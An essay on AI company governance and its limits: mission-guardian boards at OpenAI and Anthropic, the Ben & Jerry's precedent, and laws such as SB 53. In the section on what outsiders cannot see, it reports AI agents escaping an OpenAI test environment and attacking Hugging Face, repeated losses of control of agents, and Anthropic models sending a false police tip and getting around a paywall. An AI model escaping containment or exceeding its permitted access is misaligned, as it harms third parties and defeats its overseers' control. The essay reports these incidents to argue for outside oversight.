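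### Three reasons a guardian might stay passive

The claim that guardians will do too little could describe three kinds of people, each of whom would leave different evidence. Some start out independent but gradually adopt the managers' view because they depend on managers for information. Others still disagree with the managers but don't oppose them because they expect to lose. Others never disagreed much, because whoever chose them wanted agreeable colleagues.

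| Explanation | Objections during their time in office | If the company becomes less dependent on investors, suppliers or its founder | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured | Frequent at first, then fading | Little change | They defend decisions they would once have opposed |
| Expecting defeat | Mostly on cheap matters | They challenge more costly decisions | They describe disagreements they did not press |
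| Chosen to agree | Rare from the start | Little change | They defend the decisions, as they always did |

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Independent technical staff could help guardians who are at risk of capture. Guardians who expect defeat need a company with more than one source of money and computing power. Neither measure would help much if the selection process excludes people who are likely to challenge the company.

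The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman fit none of these descriptions, since they acted but lost. Their defeat may have made their successors more passive, because every director who has joined since knows that three of the four who supported the dismissal lost their seats. Musk, a business rival, alleged in a lawsuit that Altman hand-picked the new directors and that Microsoft approved them. This would suggest they were chosen for being agreeable, but the allegation needs better support.

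At Anthropic, outsiders can mainly see who is appointed to the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculated that the Trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the board by 2025. According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors had become a majority on April 14, 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) recorded that one of the Trust's four board seats was empty again by October 7. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

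Trustees who cared about having a majority would presumably hurry to fill that seat. But a slow search could reflect passivity, whatever its cause, or just the difficulty of finding a good director. Meanwhile, the trustees have been adding to their own number. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported the latest addition in October. Since the trustees consult the company before choosing a successor, the names of candidates the company discouraged would be the most useful evidence of whether trustees are chosen for their agreeableness.

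### Safety may be good for business

Commercial pressure can support safety. Anthropic's prospectus describes a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Business customers want models that behave predictably, and some researchers prefer to work for a careful company. Because researchers are scarce, they have power to push a company toward safety or away from it. Fried and Reiter write that the researchers who seemed most concerned with safety eventually left OpenAI for ventures that could compete with it.

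This is a good reply to the superstakeholder argument, which assumes too readily that shares determine what employees want. It works less well for dangers that customers and recruits cannot see. Weiss observes that a company that makes only token efforts toward its mission may get much of the reputational benefit at a lower cost. In a shorter version of his argument, he suggests that these structures may publicize a commitment better than they enforce it. And when safety is profitable, an ordinary board also has reason to choose it, so a company does not need mission guardians in those cases.

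### Guardians may work in private

A trustee who appoints a director willing to raise concerns early may never need a public confrontation. Private advice to a chief executive can also change a decision without leaving any trace. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had independent directors charged with protecting its social mission. They settled their conflicts with its owner, Unilever, in private for about two decades before a public rupture in 2021, so outsiders would have been wrong to read their earlier silence as passivity.

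Silence at Anthropic is therefore equally weak evidence for the critics' view and for the trustees' influence. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the Trust as opaque. Anthropic could make it more transparent without revealing product plans, for example by publishing how often the trustees or their directors objected to a management proposal and how often the proposal changed.

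### Can the theory be wrong?

The criticism can become untestable if critics use it to explain every outcome. If the people overseeing a lab's mission act and lose, critics can say that commercial pressure defeated them. If they do nothing, critics can say they expected to lose, and if they win, critics can say the safeguard had little commercial cost.

Weiss comes closest to avoiding this, because he expects guardians to do better when the company depends less on any particular investor, supplier or founder, and when the guardians are highly competent or the technology is mature enough for outsiders to understand. A clear counterexample would be guardians who impose an expensive delay on a company that needs money soon, over the chief executive's objections, and keep their positions afterwards. Gadinis (2026) makes the more modest and defensible claim that these structures widen the freedom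 to choose safety but never guarantee that choice.

OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company despite a December 2024 plan to end that control, which fits poorly with the idea that drift is inevitable. But outside pressure seems to have preserved the nonprofit's control, and there is no sign that its own directors had resisted the plan. This is closer to what Tallarita would expect, since, according to Board Agenda, he thinks good corporate governance can help for a while but governments will have to take charge of catastrophic risks in the long run.

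## The criticism that mission overseers answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter agree that mission guardians may give in too easily, but in their May 2026 paper they mainly argue that guardians may also do too much, costing investors a fortune while setting back the mission they meant to defend. They call this combination "double trouble" and the danger of it "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream maker where they think it first happened.

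### Agents without principals

Fried and Reiter dispute the idea that a few guardians who answer only to themselves can represent society. People who set up guardians usually also believe that a company should serve society and that directors chosen by investors can't be trusted to do it. Fried and Reiter mostly don't dispute those beliefs.

Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals". In economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, as a lawyer does for a client. Directors of an ordinary company have something like principals in its shareholders, who influence them through pay and the threat of dismissal. Neither method works on guardians. A company can't tie their pay to a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity, and if they pick their own successors, neither investors nor humanity can replace them.

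Some critics expect guardians to be passive because they have no personal reason to start a fight. Fried and Reiter worry instead that nothing corrects a guardian who starts one and handles it badly. An ordinary director who misjudges a strategy sees her shares fall and may lose her seat, but a guardian who misreads the mission or picks a fight she can't win can keep her position. Fiduciary duties do little to stop her, since the law at these companies lets her rank the mission above profit even if her efforts backfire.

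The criticism doesn't depend on overseers acting in bad faith. In an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said of OpenAI's former directors, "I'm not saying these people were bad people."

The criticism slightly overstates the freedom of OpenAI's directors, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware can intervene if the directors abandon the mission. But an attorney general who found that the directors had sincerely pursued safety would probably not examine whether they had pursued it well.

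Fried and Reiter call guardians "fully insulated" if investors cannot remove them, and "partly insulated" if a large enough majority of investors can. They put Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI in the first group and Anthropic in the second. They know of no other company that has combined outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with those investors' interests from the start.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

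By 1999 Ben & Jerry's share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. Unilever, a consumer-goods conglomerate, bought the company in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board to close the deal. Unilever filled two of its eleven seats. Independent directors held the other nine, elected one another, and could lose their seats only if a majority of them requested it. The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and brand integrity, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

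The arrangement lasted about two decades without an open break. The board says that the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and that the board's objections persuaded Unilever to keep it open. If that account is right, the board did what its designers wanted, at some cost to Unilever.

The break came on July 19, 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract after it expired at the end of 2022, because the board objected to sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Israeli law forbids businesses to refuse customers because of where they live, so Fried and Reiter conclude that the brand could leave the territories only by leaving Israel altogether. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a line to the announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the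 board publicly disowned it.

At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by permanently transferring the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had set out to end his contract, which was about to expire, but he ended up owning the business there.

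The board sued Unilever in July 2022, settled that December and sued again in November 2024. By then Unilever had announced that it would spin off its ice-cream brands, and in December 2025 they became a separate listed company, Magnum. Fried and Reiter think Unilever may have spun them off partly to get away from the guardians.

The guardians clearly defeated their own aim here, but how much they cost investors is less clear. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period after the announcement, but they note that it released disappointing results at about the same time. Gioino gives a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when many other things could have moved the price. Unilever's chief executive later announced his retirement, but the headline of the Reuters report that the paper cites for this mentions a "GSK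 debacle" and an activist investor and does not mention ice cream.

Fried and Reiter also argue that the directors exceeded their mandate. The merger documents listed priorities such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to genetically modified ingredients, and the company's articles described its mission as "nonpartisan". But the same articles, which they quote in a footnote, also refer to eliminating "injustices in our local, national and international communities", which a director could sincerely interpret as grounds for a boycott.

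Fried discloses in a note that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers, but he doesn't identify the dispute or say who called him. Contested points are worth checking against the directors' own account, though his involvement isn't a reason to dismiss the argument. In *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), Ben & Jerry's Independent Board accuses Unilever of threatening its directors, freezing their pay and selling the brand's intellectual property without their agreement. Unilever has denied censoring the company, according to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (2026).

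### The guardians could be removed after all

As the spin-off took effect, Magnum changed the Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service. This disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the parent company's two appointees on the board. The former directors call this a "board purge", while Unilever calls it a lawful application of the governance rules, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

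Fried and Reiter anticipate the objection that these guardians were accountable to the owner all along. They reply that the directors were challenging the changes in court, and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years while the damage occurred.

Events since May have weakened that reply. On August 21 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. He held that the independent directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over who sits on the board, though they could challenge the new eligibility rules. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) quotes him as writing that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively". Days later the company named three new independent directors. Ben Cohen, one of its founders, said it had added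 them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

The directors of Ben & Jerry's were therefore hard to dismiss, but Unilever easily bypassed them in the dispute over Israel. That outcome fits the view that commercial power defeats guardians at least as well as it fits the view that guardians have too much power. In a footnote, Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. A company could respond to such a misunderstanding by giving guardians less freedom to act or by giving them enough power to carry out their decisions, but the Ben & Jerry's case doesn't show which is better.

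### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk avoided the problem

Mission-driven bodies have long controlled some large companies without a comparable crisis. Fried and Reiter discuss two such companies that also have outside investors.

A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey and appoints every director. Its trustees choose their own successors, just as OpenAI's Foundation directors do. But the trust exists to fund a school, so its trustees must maintain its income from the company and would breach their duty by appointing directors who sacrificed profits to other goals. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, whose directors must put shareholders first.

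The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker, has four purposes. One is to give the company a stable basis for its business and research, which the foundation achieves just by keeping control. The other three are to support medical research, hospital research on diabetes, and scientific and humanitarian causes, all of which cost money the company has to earn.

| Company | Seats the mission body fills | What the mission requires of profits | Can investors end the arrangement? |
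|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's, 2000–2025 | Nine of eleven, on a board with limited powers | Sometimes giving them up | Not by design, though Magnum forced the directors out |
| OpenAI | All | Sometimes giving them up | No |
| Anthropic, as of May 2026 | Four of seven | Sometimes giving them up | Yes, by a supermajority |
| Hershey | All | Earning them for a school | No |
| Novo Nordisk | A majority | Earning them for research and charity | No |

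Making overseers hard to remove does not seem to be enough to cause a crisis. The overseers of Hershey and Novo Nordisk are about as hard to remove as OpenAI's, but they seldom have a reason to fight investors.

Fried and Reiter accept that the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company may make its directors keener on profit, and in this respect the directors resemble Hershey's trustees. But Hershey's trustees never have to consider whether the company should stop selling chocolate, whereas the Foundation's mission could require it to stop the release of a profitable model.

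### Their reading of OpenAI

Fried and Reiter see the same two problems in the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. The directors nearly wiped out the company's investors. Afterwards Altman was still in charge, most of the directors had gone, and researchers with a reputation for caring about safety, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, eventually left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result.

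This is weaker evidence than the Ben & Jerry's case, where the Israeli licensee ended up better off than if the board had done nothing. Altman would presumably have stayed as chief executive if the directors had not acted, so his return means that their attempt failed, not that it backfired. To show that the attempt made safety worse, we would need to know whether the researchers would have stayed without it. Fried and Reiter say only that the crisis may have caused or hastened the researchers' departures. They also allow that the directors may have dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to safety.

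They don't expect a repeat soon. OpenAI presumably chose the new directors because they would behave differently, and engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. Rivals have also caught up, so holding OpenAI back would do less good than it might have in 2023. They think the danger will grow in the longer run, because nobody can predict who will sit on the Foundation's board in twenty years, just as nobody in 2000 expected Ben & Jerry's directors to fight the company's owner over Israel.

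OpenAI's charter gives those successors wide discretion, because directors must ignore profit when deciding safety and security questions. Fried and Reiter point out that many AI projects raise such questions, so the directors will often be free, or even obliged, to disregard investors.

### Anthropic's override

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design, mainly because a supermajority of shareholders could override the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's lawyers called this power a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". They expect it to work mostly as a deterrent, with trustees backing down before shareholders use it. The Trust's purposes also include shareholders' interests, so trustees never have to ignore profit.

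They admit the override makes it more likely that the trustees will do too little. But they don't expect investors to use it when humanity is really at risk, because the investors would share the concern or fear public criticism and government intervention. That seems optimistic, because investors and trustees would be most likely to clash over whether a model was dangerous, and investors who thought it safe would see the trustees as unreasonable.

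Fried and Reiter dated their paper May 3, 2026, almost six months before Anthropic's public filing of October 26. Lichtenberg reports that the filing creates five classes of common stock. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the trustees may have more to fear from company insiders than from the outside investors in Fried and Reiter's argument.

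### Will other companies copy these structures?

Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will deliberately adopt fully insulated guardians after what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. In their summary of the paper, they expect any company that does install guardians to add an override like Anthropic's. Fried was more doubtful when he spoke to Gioino. He said somebody might use such a structure again if Anthropic's worked for 10 or 15 years, "but otherwise I don't see it". He added that needing a trust or its directors to agree can slow a company in a fast-moving business.

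The prediction has some early support, since neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their new companies guardians, according to Gioino. But founders and investors choose a company's structure and have obvious reasons to avoid one that limits them, so its unpopularity with them is weak evidence about whether it protects the public. Fried and Reiter say they don't know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are good for society, but they doubt that guardians at one or two companies can achieve much, because rivals without guardians will rush to take up any profitable project those companies abandon.

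### How much the two failures prove

Two failures among three companies is a tiny sample, and Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians will always fail. Excluding companies whose missions depend on profit is reasonable, but very few remain. The result also depends on whether one counts companies or years. Ben & Jerry's counts as one failed company, but its guardians spent about twenty years in a workable arrangement and four in open conflict.

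A guardian is meant to give up profit when the mission requires it, so harm to investors isn't a failure in itself. OpenAI warned its early investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may harm investors, and say an arrangement has clearly failed only if the guardians also undermine their mission. By that test they have one clear failure, at Ben & Jerry's, and one arguable failure, at OpenAI.

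An ice-cream boycott also differs from a decision about releasing an AI model. The boycott needed the cooperation of Unilever, which ran the business and could hand it to somebody else. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order the company not to release a model, and an outsider can't simply take over that model as the licensee took over the ice cream. Staff could leave and build something similar, but that would take time. The consequences of a mistake differ too. If overseers are too cautious, the company can usually release the model later, although it may lose customers in the meantime, but a catastrophic release might be impossible to undo.

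But the comparison supports Fried and Reiter's argument in another way. Ben & Jerry's directors had a written list of priorities and still ended up in a fight that few people would have predicted from it. A duty to benefit humanity is much vaguer. A future guardian could decide that this duty requires slower development, cheaper access for poor countries or a faster race against an authoritarian rival, and could defend any of these in good faith.

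A shareholder override would correct only some of these errors. Shareholders have a financial reason to remove trustees who wrongly block a safe and profitable model. They have much less reason to remove trustees who wrongly allow a dangerous one, at least until it starts to cost them money, and the people it might harm have no vote.

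## The case for outside checks and binding law

Many critics want governments to act for the people whom an unsafe model might harm. They argue that outsiders can neither check whether a company's internal safeguards work nor force the company to follow them. They also argue that a company that voluntarily holds back falls behind competitors that don't. If either argument is right, even a well-designed board or trust won't be enough.

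Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss Sam Altman when they were OpenAI directors, came to this view after trying to oversee the company from inside. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Among legal scholars, Tallarita thinks governments will eventually have to take charge of catastrophic risks, and Frazier has proposed a federal charter.

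Advocacy groups differ in how much they want from the law. Encode, which co-sponsored California's frontier AI law, wants companies to publish safety plans and follow them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, went much further on November 12, 2026, joining three other groups in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the four groups want to halt further development. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies don't understand their own systems well enough to protect the public from them. The complaint relies heavily on warnings by the companies' own leaders, which show what those leaders believe about the risk but not how large it is.

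### What outsiders cannot see

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker in November 2026 that it is hard to know how well a company is run because companies are "not required to make very much public". A private Delaware company doesn't have to publish its board's minutes, its directors' objections or the advice they received. Anthropic announced its Trust long before it published the Trust's governing agreement. The OpenAI Foundation, as a charity, files a public tax return that lists its directors and their pay, but the return doesn't show whether any of them opposed releasing a model.

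Outsiders therefore depend on employees, and OpenAI used to pressure departing employees to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI had to sign a promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

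Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature, though he may not have read them closely. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and dropped it from its exit papers. Press coverage put an end to these terms. The nonprofit board that had controlled OpenAI throughout either did not know about them or did not stop them.

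Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. There is no comparable evidence that Anthropic threatened to take back earned shares.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, they argued, because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were legal. They asked companies to make four promises:

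- not to ban or punish criticism over risks
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed

An incident in July 2026 showed how much a company can miss or leave out. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days and that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned what had happened from Hugging Face days later.

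Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI has said that it is improving the isolation and monitoring of its tests, and that the attack did not affect its customers' data. No court has tested the state's figures, and the two counts may define an incident differently. But without an attorney general who could issue subpoenas, outsiders would have had only OpenAI's public count. Even then, the state complains that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

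Anthropic's agents also caused trouble, as OpenAI's did. The advocacy groups' complaint cites news reports that one Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police and that another got around a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia.

### Competitors who do not hold back

Secrecy would matter less if companies reliably chose caution. One argument is that competition may prevent even sincere leaders from doing so.

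Suppose two companies each have a new model ready and could spend three more months testing it. If only one releases early, it takes $3 billion of business from the other. Each early release also risks an accident that would hurt the whole industry, with an expected cost of $1 billion to each company.

| Company A's choice | A's result if B waits | A's result if B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | $0 | −$4 billion |
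| Release early | +$2 billion | −$2 billion |

A and B are each $2 billion better off releasing early, whatever the other does. Both therefore release early and lose $2 billion each, although neither would have lost anything if both had waited. Replacing A's directors with more conscientious ones doesn't solve this, because if A waited alone, it would lose $4 billion and B's model would still come out early. A law that fined each lab more than $2 billion for releasing early would make waiting the better choice for both.

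The numbers are invented, and real companies may have more room than this, since customers don't always switch to whichever model comes out first and some pay for reliability. The example also leaves out developers beyond the law's reach. Because of them, Kreps's worry about Chinese models applies to regulation as well as to voluntary restraint.

Companies could agree among themselves to wait, but competition law makes that risky. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit, filed in September, which claims that those companies coordinated to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. The suit may fail, but any board considering a joint pause now has to take the risk of being sued into account. Companies can all obey the same statute without making any agreement with each other.

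### What the law requires now

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws specifically for developers of the most capable models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Final version signed March 27, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties began August 2, 2025; power to fine began August 2, 2026 |
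| Who has to comply | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Providers of such models in the EU, with extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Similar to California | A summary of training data; most safety documents go to the regulator |
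| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents | No protection in the act itself | The EU's general whistleblower directive applies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Board structure | No rules on who sits on the board; directors receive staff reports each quarter | No rules on who sits on the board | No rules in the act; a voluntary code covers oversight of risk |

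The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes and to explain any material change within 30 days. The developer may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties.

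A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as large. It would not change either company's decision in the two-company example. The EU's fine of 3% of turnover would exceed $2 billion only for a company with turnover above about $67 billion. None of these laws fines a company simply for releasing a model early.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes an early dispute over whether a company had followed its own framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity, but replied that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It said its framework's wording on this was "ambiguous" and acknowledged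 that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. A company that can clarify its promise when it releases a model has a lot of discretion, even if the promise is legally binding.

New York's law gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law could therefore become stricter than California's without another vote by the legislature. But New York has already softened it once, in an amendment that lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

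CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. A company can show that it complies by following the EU's code of practice, under which signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, for instance to a board committee. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is optional, but the duties in the EU AI Act still apply to Meta.

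### Whistleblowers and boards

SB 53 grants part of what the *Right to Warn* letter requested. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, update them monthly on its investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The developer need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This gives directors a source of information other than the chief executive's account, which is probably the law's most useful contribution to corporate governance.

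The protection is narrow, however. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to notice a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to newspapers. It also does not ban non-disparagement agreements that leave those channels open.

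The EU's whistleblower directive is broader and can protect public disclosure in some circumstances, but it probably gives little protection to staff in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their work.

None of these laws specifies who appoints directors, how independent they must be or whether they can stop a release. SB 53 does require a company's framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. A company whose framework required a board committee to approve every dangerous model could therefore face a penalty for skipping the committee. A vaguer description would avoid that risk. The terms that two attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI address control of the board much more directly, but they bind only OpenAI.

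### The law was in force when the agents escaped

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, SB 53 had applied for about six months, and OpenAI's nonprofit and safety committee were in place. The attack therefore counts against the claim that internal structures are enough, but it doesn't show that the present law is enough.

It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack met each of those conditions. The Assembly's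 analysis shows that legislators deliberately limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's November 16 lawsuit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, which are much older than SB 53 and apply to all kinds of business. He is asking for court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each defendant, including the OpenAI Foundation, for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The court orders could matter far more than the fines, since a judge could require specific changes to how OpenAI tests its models.

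### What a stock-market listing adds

Securities law forces companies to disclose information to investors that they might prefer to keep private. Since its listing, Anthropic has had to file quarterly and annual reports. It must also generally announce a director's departure within four business days, so the public should no longer have to work out from scattered announcements how many of the Trust's seats are filled.

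A public offering also exposes Anthropic to more liability for false statements. People who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement misstated or omitted a material fact, and they don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive them. Its directors are liable too unless they investigated with reasonable care. For most later statements, investors must show that the company lied or was reckless. If Anthropic falsely told investors that it tested every model for a certain danger, they could sue once the truth came out and the share price fell.

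This law protects people who lose money on shares. It gives no claim to someone harmed by a model, and a company that describes a danger honestly has usually done what the law requires. According to the advocacy groups' complaint, Anthropic says in its amended prospectus that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the insurance industry to cover. Investors and the public now have this information, but disclosing the danger doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything about it. SB 53, by contrast, expressly excludes a fall in the value of shares from the damage it covers.

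General promises are also hard to enforce. ABC News reports that Google featured its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus. The motto was not legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

A stock market listing is also a weaker check on AI companies that belong to larger groups. The parent company must disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor in the whole group, so a safety problem that would be serious for Anthropic may be too small to report at Alphabet. OpenAI has no public shares and files no such reports. The law still forbids it to defraud people who buy its shares privately or to stop staff from reporting violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the commission to investigate whether OpenAI's employment agreements had stopped staff from reporting violations.

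### Slow laws, inexpert regulators and paperwork

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about a year and a half before it takes effect. AI companies release several generations of models in that time. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, so regulation should start with mandatory transparency. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against letting a regulator update them, as New York has done.

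Governments can also act quickly when they want to. Bonta sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that had already demanded answers. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the federal government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. But restricting who may use a model does not make it safer for those who still have access.

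Regulators' lack of expertise is a more serious problem, because they have to judge evidence that the companies produce. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, describe Bonta's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". A few specialists can't match the technical staff of five large companies, but they may not need to, because checking whether a company ran the tests it promised is easier than designing them. Neither side's experts can resolve questions on which the science is unsettled, such as how to measure a model's independence.

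Independent evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, and New York dropped a similar requirement. According to CSIS, Illinois has kept one in its new law, SB 315. Without such a requirement, a California company's report must still describe the extent of third-party involvement, but there may have been none.

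Mandatory disclosure could become a formality. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while those that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details, and meet some of the requirements with the technical reports they already published alongside new models. Even so, journalists, investors and the groups that score companies' safety promises can compare standard reports from year to year, and a company can now be penalized for a false statement in one.

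### Federal plans to override the states

Congress has considered several drafts for regulating frontier AI but has passed none, so no federal statute sets out who must publish a safety framework, what protection AI whistleblowers have, what penalties apply or how an AI company's board must work. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release. CSIS lists testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, but not with Meta.

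The administration has put more effort into limiting state laws. An executive order of December 11, 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state rules that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also created a litigation task force and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these efforts depend on the courts or Congress.

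Two drafts in Congress would have overridden state laws on different terms. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) covers a House proposal from June, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have paired the override with a duty of care for companies and a government power to block unsafe models. This would have given the public a much stronger check than any state law does.

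There is a reasonable argument for a single national rule, though it applies better to laws that states might pass later than to the current ones. A legal scholar writing in Notice & Comment points out that a company cannot train a separate frontier model for each state, since one training run can take months and cost a great deal. A state that regulates training therefore regulates it for everyone. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents and follow them, and the state laws already resemble one another closely.

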